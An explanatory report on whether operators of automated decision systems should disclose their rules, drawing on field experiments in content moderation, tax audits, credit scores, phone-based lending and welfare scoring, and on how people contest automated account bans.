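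It is less clear that users learned the rules. If the feature taught them, it should have helped newcomers most, but it helped people who had not visited the subreddit in the previous 90 days about as much as everyone else. Regular users may not have known the bot's exact rules either, in which case both groups could have learned from it. Researchers could test whether users learned the rules by switching the feature off for some of them after a month and seeing whether their posts still complied. The trial also can't separate the effect of telling users about a rule from the effect of preventing them from breaking it, because the software did both.

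Human moderators did not remove significantly fewer posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users reworded their posts just enough to get past the bot.

### Telling firms the odds of an audit

According to KEYT, the head of the US Internal Revenue Service has said the agency uses AI to identify areas at high risk of noncompliance and fraud. A human auditor then examines a firm's accounts, but the firm usually can't see why it was chosen or how likely that was.

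In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when firms learn their odds of being audited. In August 2015, 20,440 small and medium-sized firms received certified letters from Uruguay's tax authority. In the main experiment, 2,064 firms got a letter with only general information about the authority. Another 10,272 got the same letter plus a paragraph giving the chance that the authority would audit that year's tax returns within three years, and the penalty if it found evasion. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of the paragraph from the effect of hearing from the tax authority at all.

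They also needed to give similar firms different odds without lying to any of them. For each firm, they drew a random sample of 50 firms of similar size and calculated how many had been audited and what penalties they had paid. Small samples vary by chance, so the odds in the letters ranged from 2 to 25 percent and averaged 11.7 percent. The penalties ranged from 15 to 68 percent of the unpaid tax and averaged 30.6 percent. A footnote in the letter explained how they had estimated the figures.

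Over the next year, firms whose letters stated the odds and penalties paid about 7.0 percent more value-added tax than firms that got the general letter. They also paid more in other taxes, so they were not just shifting their evasion to those taxes. In the second year the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant.

In a survey nine months after the letters, firms that had not been told the odds put the chance of an audit at 40.7 percent on average, about three and a half times the true figure. Their average guess about the penalty, 30.5 percent, was almost exactly right. Bérgolo and colleagues point out that the authority publicizes penalties much more than audit rates. They suggest that firms overestimate the odds because audits are memorable and people talk about them. Firms that had recently been audited put the chance at 63.9 percent, compared with 38.1 percent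 for the rest.

Firms that had received the odds guessed, on average, that the chance of an audit was 35.2 percent, which was lower than the other firms' guess, yet they had paid more tax.

### Why this contradicts the standard model

In the standard economic model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972, a firm weighs the tax it could save against the penalty it would expect to pay. If the chance of an audit is *p* and the penalty is a share *θ* of the unpaid tax, each dollar of hidden tax brings an expected gain of

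(1 − *p*) − *pθ*

With a penalty of 30 percent, a firm that puts the chance of an audit at 40.7 percent expects to gain about $47 by hiding $100 of tax. The expected gain rises to $54 if the firm puts the chance at 35.2 percent, and to $85 if it uses the true average of 11.7 percent. Letters that lower a firm's estimate of the chance of an audit should therefore encourage it to evade more.

This simple version implies that firms should hide everything, but the estimated evasion rate in Uruguay was 26 percent. Bérgolo and colleagues therefore adjusted the model to match that rate, for example by assuming that firms dislike risk and that the authority can catch them without an audit. Their preferred version predicts that firms will pay about 4.5 percent more tax for each additional percentage point in the odds. In the experiment, the best estimate was 0.06 percent less, with a margin of error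 from 0.54 percent less to 0.41 percent more. This result would be incompatible with the prediction even if firms had changed their estimate of the odds by only a tenth of a point for each point in the letter.

The margin of error includes a small response. At its upper end, a firm told 20 percent would pay about 4 percent more than one told 10 percent, which is not trivial compared with an overall effect of 7 percent.

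In a separate part of the experiment, the authority made blunter threats to 4,048 firms already on a list for possible audits. It committed to auditing 25 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other the following year, and told each group its rate. Bérgolo and colleagues describe the difference in tax paid between the groups as small and statistically insignificant, but their estimate is that firms facing the higher odds paid about 5 percent more. This is far less than the standard model predicts, though too large to treat as evidence that firms ignored the number completely.

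### Whether fear crowds out probability

Bérgolo and colleagues, who compare audits to scarecrows in their paper's title, think the letters worked by frightening people. On this view, a frightened person reacts to the possibility of an audit and gives little thought to how likely it is, which psychologists call probability neglect. An owner could read and believe that the odds are lower than she thought and still pay more tax because the letter made her imagine an auditor coming.

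The main rival explanation is salience, meaning that the letter reminded firms of audits they had not been thinking about. Bérgolo and colleagues reject it because a reminder should wear off quickly, and because a reminder of high odds should have more effect than a reminder of low ones. The first reason is weaker, because an owner who starts recording every sale after a reminder may keep doing so for months, and the effect did fade in the second year.

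Another letter gives some reason to doubt that fear explains the response. It didn't mention audits, but listed the schools, police cars and doctors' hours that the country could afford if people evaded less. Firms that received it paid 5.1 percent more in the first year, but the effect was gone by the second. Fear of an audit may explain why the audit letters worked for longer, but a pointed message about evasion seems to have had some effect without it. Nobody measured how frightened the recipients were. The evidence for fear comes from laboratory studies and surveys of other taxpayers. In one survey, 61 percent of Americans said that fear of an audit influenced how honestly they reported their taxes.

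More recent evidence fits either explanation. *Location Matters* (Dong, Satyadini and Sinning, 2025) reports an experiment with 12,000 small Indonesian businesses, some of which received no letter. Letters about enforcement, letters with information and letters about public goods all improved compliance, and the enforcement letters improved it most.

### What the tax survey can't show

The claim that firms paid more while they thought an audit was less likely depends on the survey, which has several weaknesses. The authority invited 3,867 firms by email, and 948 (24.5 percent) started to answer. The comparison of beliefs uses 365 firms that had received the odds and 137 that had not. The researchers could not be sure that the person answering had read the letter. Many respondents also answered exactly 50 percent, which people sometimes use to mean that they have no idea. Without those answers,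 though, the average guess in the uninformed group was still 34.1 percent.

The nine-month delay is a more serious problem. Bérgolo and colleagues note that firms that evade less are less likely to be audited, so a firm that had become more honest might correctly report lower odds of an audit. The letter could have raised an owner's estimate in September, led her to pay more tax, and left her feeling safe by the following May. The survey question was about "a company like yours", so the answers can't rule this out. A survey within days of the letters would have been much more informative.

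However, the finding that the stated odds made little difference is the better evidence against the standard model, because it comes from tax records rather than the survey.

### Showing borrowers their credit scores

American lenders use FICO scores to judge how risky a borrower is. The score's developer, Fair Isaac, keeps the formula secret but publishes the main ingredients, such as payment history and debt. In June 2015 the student lender Sallie Mae began showing customers their scores on its website. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, studied 406,994 of its borrowers. About 90 percent, chosen at random, received quarterly emails saying they could look up their score. The rest could also look it up but got no emails.

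After a year, 17.5 percent of the borrowers without emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. The share was 0.7 percentage points (4 percent) lower among those who got the emails, and their average score was 0.7 points higher, on a base of 676. After two years, the effect on late payments was no longer significant, but the effect on scores largely lasted.

These averages include many people who ignored the emails. Fewer than half of the recipients opened one in the first year, and the emails raised the share who viewed their score by only about 8 percentage points. If the emails worked only by getting people to view their scores, the whole effect came from that small group, and Homonoff and colleagues calculate that viewing a score cut a person's chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points. That estimate is probably too high if some people saw an email from their lender,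 remembered a bill and paid it without viewing their score.

A year into the experiment, Sallie Mae also asked borrowers what they thought their credit scores were. The right range was picked by 51.5 percent of respondents who had not received emails. The emails raised that share by 7.1 percentage points and lowered the share who overestimated their score by 3.4 percentage points, but did not significantly change the share who underestimated it. Only 3,511 people answered, fewer than 1 percent of those asked, and they were older and had better scores than the rest.

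The emails did not detectably improve people's understanding of what the score rewards. Most respondents already knew which habits help or hurt a score, and over 90 percent gave the right answer on all but one. Their folk model of the scoring system was therefore good enough for everyday purposes before the experiment, but some were wrong about how the system rated them.

### Accuracy, attention and other people

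Of these, the tax experiment best separates the effect of a more accurate folk model from that of a simple reminder, because the two should have had opposite effects. Firms thought audits were far more common than they were, so learning the real odds should have made them bolder, while a reminder should have made them more careful. They became more careful. The experiment also doesn't support keeping people's exaggerated fears alive to increase compliance, since the authority published the real odds and still collected more tax.

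The credit-score experiment can't directly separate the effect of learning that your score is worse than you thought from the effect of being reminded of your debts, since both are reasons to pay on time. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that better knowledge of the score explains between a quarter and a half of the drop in late payments. They based this on borrowers who got no emails, among whom those who knew their scores paid late less often. But careful people may be more likely both to know their scores and to pay on time, so the true share could be lower.

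Repeated reminders don't seem to have been necessary. Sallie Mae stopped emailing 37,393 borrowers after three quarters, and a year later they were doing about as well as those who still got emails. The first email could still have worked as a reminder, for example by leading someone to set up automatic payments.

Matias favors a third explanation for the r/science results, that people learned what others consider acceptable. According to Inverse, he writes that the message may have made newcomers more comfortable joining in by showing that the group keeps to some norms. This plausibly explains the rise in participation, because people deciding whether to join a discussion have good reason to care whether others will be abusive. It is harder to show that it explains the better compliance, because the message also threatened removal and mentioned 1,200 moderators, so newcomers may have complied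 either to fit in or because they expected to be caught.

Elsewhere, telling people about their peers has done little to improve conduct. Some of Sallie Mae's emails added that many of the borrower's peers were building strong financial futures, but those emails worked no better than the plain version. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of several messages before they used an imitation social media feed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of. None of the seven types significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content, although describing what others do increased engagement with relatively harmless posts. This roughly fits the idea that norms mainly affect whether people join in.

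### Disclosing how an AI system decides

Most recent studies of AI systems haven't measured behavior. In January 2026, Macquarie University's *AI bosses are creating a new problem for gig workers* described an experiment with more than 1,100 gig workers that tested how different explanations of an algorithm's decisions affected their acceptance of those decisions. Some explanation helped, but several kinds at once could overwhelm people. Miles Yang, one of the researchers, gave Information Age the example of a delivery rider trying to take in a data log and a complex hypothetical scenario while weaving through traffic. Workers can accept a decision without changing how they work, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclosure would change their behavior.

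An earlier field experiment, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, did measure productivity. It found evidence that AI feedback made employees more productive, but that telling them the feedback came from an AI made them less productive. The employer disclosed only that it used AI, not what the AI rewards.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) examined an assumption behind publishing rules, that people can predict what a system will do. The researchers showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. People did well when the algorithm followed a single idea, the idea was familiar, and the algorithm applied it much as they would. If any of these conditions was missing, their guesses were close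 to random. More complex algorithms were not always harder to predict. People could predict some rankings made by large language models but failed to predict some made by counting words.

Nobody in that experiment read a published rule or risked a penalty, but it suggests why the older results may not carry over to AI enforcers. Users and software can apply a rule that titles must end with a question mark in the same way, but they may apply "Be respectful" differently if a classifier has learned to treat certain dialects or swear words as disrespectful. A user could agree with that rule, try to follow it and still be unable to predict which posts will be removed.

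An operator could get around this by showing users the classifier's result for a draft before they post it, as Post Guidance does with simpler rules. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest extending the feature to machine-learning models. Users would then learn the rule as the classifier applies it, including its mistakes, but anyone trying to post abuse could keep editing until the draft passed.

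## When knowing the rule lets people game it

Someone who keeps editing an abusive post until a filter accepts it is gaming the filter. Gaming means changing what a system measures without changing the quality its operator wants it to detect. Operators often keep the rules a system applies secret because they fear gaming, and sometimes that is reasonable. But secrecy can also make the system's decisions worse.

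### Where gaming ends

In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) distinguishes features that affect a person's real quality from features that are only correlated with it. A student who studies more to get into a school becomes a better candidate, but a borrower who opens extra credit cards to raise her score is no more likely to repay a loan. Both want to be accepted, so we can't distinguish gaming from improvement by motive.

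A job candidate who memorizes answers to common interview questions is harder to classify. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) mentions this as a way of looking more qualified than one is, but the candidate may also pick up some real skill. An interviewer could check by asking a question she hasn't prepared for. If she answers it better than she would have before memorizing the others, she has improved.

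A borrower who gets a lender to delete a false record of a late payment raises her score without becoming more reliable. She isn't gaming the score, because she has corrected false information. But suppose her file contains two mistakes, an on-time payment marked late and a late payment marked on time, and she reports only the one that hurts her. Her score may now be less accurate than when the mistakes canceled out. This still seems closer to correction than to gaming, since everything she reported is true and the lender can check the rest of the file.

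Lawful avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a rule doesn't apply. Someone who works fewer hours to stay under the income limit for a benefit really does have a lower income, which is what the rule is about. But suppose the agency estimates poverty by counting possessions, and a family sells its television before the interview. The family is gaming the rule, even though it has broken no law and told no lie, because it is no poorer than before.

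People who know a rule can game it by misreporting what they own, which is easier than getting rid of it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an Indonesian study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey.

### The case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy holds only if publishing a rule would show people what the system measures, they wouldn't find out otherwise, they could easily change those measurements, and the changes would lead to worse decisions. Hiding the rule does little to prevent gaming if people would work it out anyway or if the measurements are hard to fake.

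Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested much of this in a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use. It imitated the lending apps then common in Kenya, which used phone data to choose borrowers. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers told some participants only the characteristic. Others also saw the formula, including how much each call or text added to or subtracted from their payment, and could use sliders to calculate their earnings.

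Disclosure taught people the rule. Among participants who saw the formulas, 75.4 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 38.5 percent among those who didn't. The income formula, for example, paid for making calls and deducted money for sending texts. Participants who had to guess how high earners use their phones got no help from whatever folk models they had. On average, they made fewer calls and sent more texts, though these changes could easily be due to chance.

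This suggests that secrecy can keep ordinary users from gaming a rule, at least for a while. But each challenge lasted only six days, and a real lender's rule may stay in place for months. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied an African lender's decisions for several months and then took $30,000 in one day. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score using data donated by members of the public. Secrecy is therefore likely to work least well against determined, organized people, who are often the ones an operator most wants to keep out.

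### How cheap the measurements are to fake

Before testing the formulas, Björkegren and colleagues spent several weeks paying participants to change one behavior at a time. One challenge offered 12 shillings for every incoming call. Because they set the payments at random, they could estimate how hard each behavior was to change.

In their model, the effort of faking grows with the square of the change. If someone earns *β* cents for each additional unit of a behavior, and *c* measures how hard the behavior is to change, then changing it by *x* units gives her a net gain of

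*βx* − ½*cx*²

The gain is largest when *x* = *β*/*c*. The researchers estimated *c* at 0.035 for sending texts, 0.48 for making calls and about 6 for the number of different people who text the participant. A payment of one cent per unit would therefore lead a participant to send about 29 more texts a week and make two more calls, but would increase the number of people who text them by only a sixth of a person.

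The 2026 online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight lists dozens of these estimates. The largest, for time spent near the research office, is above 180 billion, which presumably means only that the payments had no measurable effect. The assumption that people can easily fake measurements therefore held for some behaviors but not others, and an operator can often choose which behaviors to use.

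### How much accuracy disclosure cost

Faking makes decisions less accurate mainly when some people do it more than others, as with job applicants who exaggerate their analytical thinking. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as people at the 10th.

The researchers compared what the app paid each person with what it would have paid if it had known the person's true characteristic. Showing participants the formula raised a standard prediction model's typical error across all the characteristics by 23 percent, from $3.78 to $4.64.

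They also built a model that accounted for manipulation by putting less weight on behaviors that people could easily change. For income, the standard formula deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent. The new one deducted about 0.1 cents per text, plus a similar amount for each evening text, because evening texts were harder to manipulate. When participants could see the new model's formulas, its typical error was $4.13. That was about 11 percent higher than when the same model was secret ($3.71), and 9.3 percent higher than the secret standard model's error. In the 2020 version of the study, the last figure was about 8 percent.

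These estimates are imprecise. Based on the reported standard errors, the 23 percent figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent, and the 9.3 percent figure from about 1 to 18 percent.

The predictions were also weak to begin with. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income or intelligence, so guessing the average for everyone would have increased the typical error by less than 1.5 percent. For these two characteristics, even a small loss of accuracy could make a model worse than guessing the average. Some of the other characteristics, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week, were probably easier to predict. The experiment is good evidence that expecting manipulation reduces the damage from disclosure, but it doesn't show that the disclosed formulas were still worth using.

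Many operators keep their rules secret and retrain their models on recent data when people start gaming them. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case chosen to show how badly retraining can go, in which people fully understood each new rule. The retrained model kept switching between relying heavily on an easily faked behavior and nearly ignoring it. Each version looked accurate on the previous round's data but failed once people responded to it.

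### Strategic classification and the price of opacity

In computer science, strategic classification is the problem of sorting people who can change their features to get a better result. In the standard model, which Moritz Hardt and three co-authors set out in 2016, an assessor chooses and announces a rule, anticipating that each person will then decide whether faking is worth the effort. Hardt and his co-authors assumed that people know the rule because secrets leak and outsiders can learn from past decisions.

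Ghalme and colleagues studied what happens when an assessor designs a rule assuming people will know it, but then hides it. They define the price of opacity as the assessor's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If the price is positive, the assessor would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Suppose applicants' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those at 5 or above are qualified. For every applicant, passing is worth the trouble of faking up to two points, but no more. An assessor who expects this faking sets the cutoff at 7, while a naive assessor sets it at 5.

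| Actual cutoff | Cutoff people believe in | Who gets the wrong decision | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7 | Nobody | 0% |
| 7 | 6 | Qualified people between 5 and 7 fail | 20% |
| 7 | 8 | Qualified people between 5 and 6 fail | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | Unqualified people between 3 and 5 pass | 20% |
| 5 | 8 | Nobody | 0% |

When the assessor announces the cutoff of 7, everyone between 5 and 7 fakes their way up to it, while people below 5 don't find faking worthwhile. If the assessor hides the cutoff and people guess 6, those between 5 and 6 fake only up to 6, and those between 6 and 7 don't fake because they think they are already safe. Everyone between 5 and 7 then fails, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. If people guess 8, those between 6 and 8 fake up to 8 and pass, but those between 5 and 6 give up, so the price of opacity is 10 points.

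A much smaller mistake can do just as much damage. If people guess 6.9, everyone between 5 and 6.9 fakes their way up to 6.9 and falls just short of the real cutoff of 7, while those between 6.9 and 7 don't bother to fake. The error rate is again 20 percent, although only 1 percent of applicants start out between the two cutoffs. With a guess of 7.1, the error rate would be only 1 percent. Real applicants who were unsure would probably aim a little high, which would prevent much of the harm.

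Secrecy helps the naive assessor. If people know that the cutoff is 5, unqualified people who score between 3 and 5 fake their way in. If people wrongly guess that it is 8, nobody below 6 tries to fake, and everyone who is qualified still passes. Secrecy then lowers the error rate by 20 percentage points, so the price of opacity is minus 20. But this depends on people's guess staying far too high. If it fell to 6, unqualified people between 4 and 5 would fake a score of 6 and get in, and the error rate would be 10 percent.

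With the announced cutoff of 7, a fifth of applicants have to fake, by one point on average, to get a decision they already deserved. The error rate doesn't measure this drawback. These applicants are gaming the test by the usual definition, but their faking doesn't make decisions worse here, and the assessor needs it to reach the right ones.

### When hiding a rule must backfire

Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity, the increase in the error rate from hiding a rule, is positive whenever secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule gets wrong. This is because secrecy can correct only decisions that the published rule would have got wrong. Suppose the published rule gets 10 percent of decisions wrong, and hiding it changes the outcome for 25 percent of people. At most 10 points of that 25 can be corrections, so at least 15 must be new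 mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 5 points. In their model, everyone whose outcome changes would have passed under the published rule and fails under the hidden one.

They also simulated the effect using 20,222 records from the American lending site Prosper. Each simulated borrower learned the rule from a sample of other people's results and then changed their own features. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw only a few cases, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. One borrower would have got a loan without changing anything. But nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she wrongly concluded that she had to change her features, and the lender refused her because of the changes. Borrowers with few contacts tended to do worst, for much the same reason as the groups in Bechavod and colleagues' work that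 had less to learn from their peers.

The study used real Prosper records, but it simulated people's responses and treated Prosper's own risk scores as the truth about who deserved a loan. In Kenya, where real people responded, secrecy made both models more accurate. That may be because the Kenyan payments rose gradually with the score. No qualified person had to inflate her score to clear a raised cutoff, so people who did nothing, or guessed wrong, barely reduced the model's accuracy. Hiding a rule is more dangerous when the operator has set a strict cutoff on the assumption that everyone will inflate their score.

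An operator could avoid the problem by designing the rule around what people believe about it. Ghalme and colleagues show that this is possible in principle if the operator knows how people will respond. But an operator that hides its rule usually has to guess at people's folk models.

### Partial disclosure and rules from the past

Cohen and colleagues consider assessors who truthfully narrow down the possible rules without revealing the exact one. For example, a technology company might tell candidates which topics its interviews cover, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral.

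Suppose the applicants are the same as in the earlier example, but the cutoff is 6 and the assessor can't change it. If the assessor announces it, unqualified people between 4 and 5 fake their way in, so 10 percent of decisions are wrong. Suppose instead that the assessor says nothing, and people think the cutoff is equally likely to be 1, 3, 6 or 9. For people just below 6, reaching 6 adds a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 2, so they will fake at most half a point. Qualified people between 5 and 5.5 don't fake, so they are rejected, and only 5 percent of decisions are wrong.

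If the assessor truthfully says that the cutoff is above 5, the only possible cutoffs left are 6 and 9. It is now worth faking up to one point to reach 6. Everyone between 5 and 6 does so and nobody below 5 does, so all the errors disappear.

An assessor would need to know a lot about people's beliefs to find the right statement. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best one is computationally intractable in general, even when a single test score determines who passes. The benefit can also depend on leaving people mistaken. In one of their examples, announcing the cutoff leads to correct decisions for 55 percent of people, while a partial disclosure leads to correct decisions for everyone. But people in that example start out 90 percent sure of a wrong cutoff, and the partial disclosure doesn't change that belief. People could fairly resent an operator that relied on this, even though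 the disclosure was true.

People can also learn from old rules. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) point out in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that universities often publish past admission cutoffs. In their model, applicants can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. If last year's cutoff was 6 and this year's is 7, applicants who look only at last year's will make the same wrong guess that caused 20 percent errors in the example above.

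Shao and colleagues show that hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes an assessor makes in the worst case. In some conditions the factor is about 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight people give each rule relative to the one that followed it, so a *γ* of 0.9 gives a factor of about 10. In other conditions the factor depends on how many different kinds of applicants can make themselves look the same. These results assume an unlucky sequence of applicants, so the increase could ordinarily be much smaller. The extra mistakes also depend on the assessor changing the hidden rule. If the rule stayed the same, people could soon infer it from the average of past rules.

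### Who did the gaming in Colombia

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households to decide who could receive social benefits. A computer program turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people. Sometime after July 1997, the municipal officials who ran the interviews received the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, many more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Separate household surveys, in which nobody could gain from a low score, showed no such gap.

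One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, and every one of them scored 31. The records gave them all the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker. Families lying independently could hardly have produced identical records, so the gaming of scores doesn't prove that families will cheat if they know the formula.

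Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below the cutoff and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. Most recorded scores in the dataset matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people mostly falsified the answers rather than the final scores.

The gap at 47 was also larger in municipalities with close mayoral elections. Camacho and Conover argue that local politicians lowered scores to win votes. Mayors couldn't run for immediate re-election, but they could help their parties or their own later careers. There was some evidence of less manipulation where more people read newspapers or there were more community organizations, perhaps because officials there were more likely to get caught.

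The suspicious answers cover only about 2 percent of the people in the records, so they can't show who was responsible for the rest of the gap. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families hiding possessions and borrowing children. Politicians also gained another reason to offer low scores around the time the formula was released, because people were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview. Still, the timing and the mass-produced answers make a strong case that officials used the formula to cheat. According to the 2020 version of the Kenyan study, a later version of Camacho and Conover's paper estimated that the manipulation was equivalent to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

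Governments still use this kind of score. Kenya's Social Health Authority asks people dozens of questions about how they live and what they own, then uses machine learning to predict their income and set what they pay for health coverage, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

### What is safer to publish

An operator can usually publish what it wants people to do, such as end a forum title with a question mark or repay a loan on time, because people who act on the rule are giving the operator what it wants. Saying which factors a system ignores is also fairly safe, since it spares honest people wasted effort and gives cheats little they can use. The odds of an audit can also be safe to publish, unlike the tax return entries that trigger one. In Uruguay, firms that learned the real odds paid more tax.

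Publishing exact weights and cutoffs is riskier, but the risk depends on what they apply to. It makes most sense when the measurements are hard to fake, or when people can only score better by actually improving. It also makes sense when the operator has raised a cutoff to allow for faking, because qualified people who don't know about the increase may fall short. The case for secrecy is strongest for easily faked signals used to detect deliberate abuse, such as signs of a hijacked account. Even then, the operator can say what kind of abuse it is looking for, what the penalty is and how often it makes mistakes.

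Operators can test which measurements are easy to fake instead of relying on intuition. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different phone behaviors. The costs of changing each behavior implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with those measured in the experiment. Before deciding what to publish, an operator could run a similar experiment, paying volunteers to change individual measurements.

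Colombia's experience also suggests that operators should worry about who can alter the data as well as who knows the rule. Keeping the formula from the public would not have stopped officials who had it and controlled the interview records. Checking for identical answers or re-interviewing a random sample of families would have protected the data more directly.

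## What people need to know to contest an automated decision

An operator that hides a rule from cheats also hides it from people who could use it to show that a decision against them was wrong. Those people need contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong.

### Explanation and human review are not enough

An explanation alone doesn't make a decision contestable, because a bank could tell an applicant exactly why it refused her a loan and then ignore her reply.

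Human review doesn't guarantee that people can contest a decision either. In 2025 a man spent a month appealing an Instagram ban. According to Slashdot's summary of BBC reporting, the BBC understood that a human moderator had double-checked the case in June and decided he had broken a rule. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and told him he had done nothing wrong. None of the banned users in the BBC's examples ever learned which post was the problem, so they could not have told a moderator anything useful about it.

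A correction also has to last. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about this man's case, Instagram banned him again. Another user, Michael Marotta, wrote on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that Meta had suspended and reinstated his account several times before disabling it permanently.

The law also treats contesting a decision as separate from having a human intervene. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, provides both a right to contest certain automated decisions and a right to human intervention. In principle, software could handle an appeal well if it took account of the information the person provided and corrected the mistake.

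### Why an appeal without a stated reason rests on a guess

Someone contesting a penalty can argue that she didn't do what the operator thinks she did, that the rules allow what she did, that she had an excuse, or that the penalty is too harsh. For nearly all of these arguments, she needs to know which act the operator objected to. If the notice doesn't identify the act, she has to infer it from what she remembers doing and what she has heard about the system. Her argument then depends on a folk model, and if the model is wrong, the argument is probably irrelevant.

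She could avoid guessing by saying only that she broke no rule and asking someone to look again. This may work if the operator's records show the mistake and the reviewer examines them with an open mind. It won't work if only she knows the deciding fact, for example that a stranger was using her account that week.

*Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026 and could reach only AI chatbots. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She suspected a hacker because she found a record of suspicious login attempts and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. A reviewer would have needed this evidence if she was right, but it would have been irrelevant if Meta had objected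 to one of her old photos. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again.

Having only one appeal makes guessing riskier. Suppose a user can think of five equally likely causes. If she argues about only one, she has an 80 percent chance of choosing the wrong one. If she covers all five, she may confess to four things the operator didn't know about.

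Telling people which rule they allegedly broke doesn't always help them contest the decision. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts, according to *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. An owner who knew only the accusation would naturally defend her own photos, but she would need to show that someone else had been posting.

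### An appeal that blamed the wrong tool

A developer described a misdirected appeal in *Appeal*, a 2026 post on Google's forum. Google had suspended the developer's access to Antigravity and Gemini CLI. The developer assumed the cause was OpenClaw, which they had briefly connected to their Google login and removed before the suspension. In their appeal, they acknowledged the policy on third-party tools, and Google restored their access in three days.

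Google then suspended the developer again. The developer now believed the real cause was an extension called Antigravity Quota, which they had thought was just a usage monitor. It had a feature that automatically sent messages to trigger early quota resets, and it had kept running after the first appeal. On 21 May the developer wrote that the second suspension was still unresolved.

This is one person's account, and the second diagnosis, like the first, is a belief. The developer also had an interest in presenting the second violation as an honest mistake. But if the account is right, the success of the first appeal did harm. Getting access back seemed to confirm that OpenClaw had been the problem, although Google may have reinstated the developer simply for acknowledging the policy. The developer therefore had no reason to search for another cause, and ended up looking like a repeat offender.

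### One notice in three versions

Suppose the extension really was the cause. Google could have written the first notice in several ways. The wording and details below are invented.

| Notice | What the developer could do |
| --- | --- |
| "We have suspended your access because you violated our terms." | Guess the cause, or ask Google to look again |
| "We have suspended your access because a third-party tool used your login to send requests." | Look for such tools and dispute how the rule applies to them |
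| "We have suspended your access because the Antigravity Quota extension sent automatic messages through your login on three days last week. Software made this decision, and no person has reviewed it. You can remove the extension or tell us why we are wrong." | Remove the right tool, or show that they never installed it or that someone else was using the login |

The second notice describes both OpenClaw and the extension, so a developer who already suspected OpenClaw would take it as confirmation and make the same mistake. A good notice therefore has to rule out the wrong explanations people are likely to think of.

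The third notice does this. Someone who had never installed the extension could also tell from it at once that Google had made a mistake, and could say so. But the notice doesn't reveal how Google detected the messages or how many it would have tolerated.

Some classifiers weigh hundreds of signals, and no single signal causes the decision. The operator can still tell the user which post or period of activity led to the decision and what would have changed it. This doesn't help if the notice misreports what the system reacted to, so the operator also has to check its notices against its own records.

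### Appeals at Meta in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement over the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. It also began rolling out an AI support assistant that can explain why Meta removed a post and how to appeal.

Constantin writes that Meta said AI would handle appeals as well, but Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises that people will still make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". Both could be true if software handles the early stages and a person sees only the appeals that get past them.

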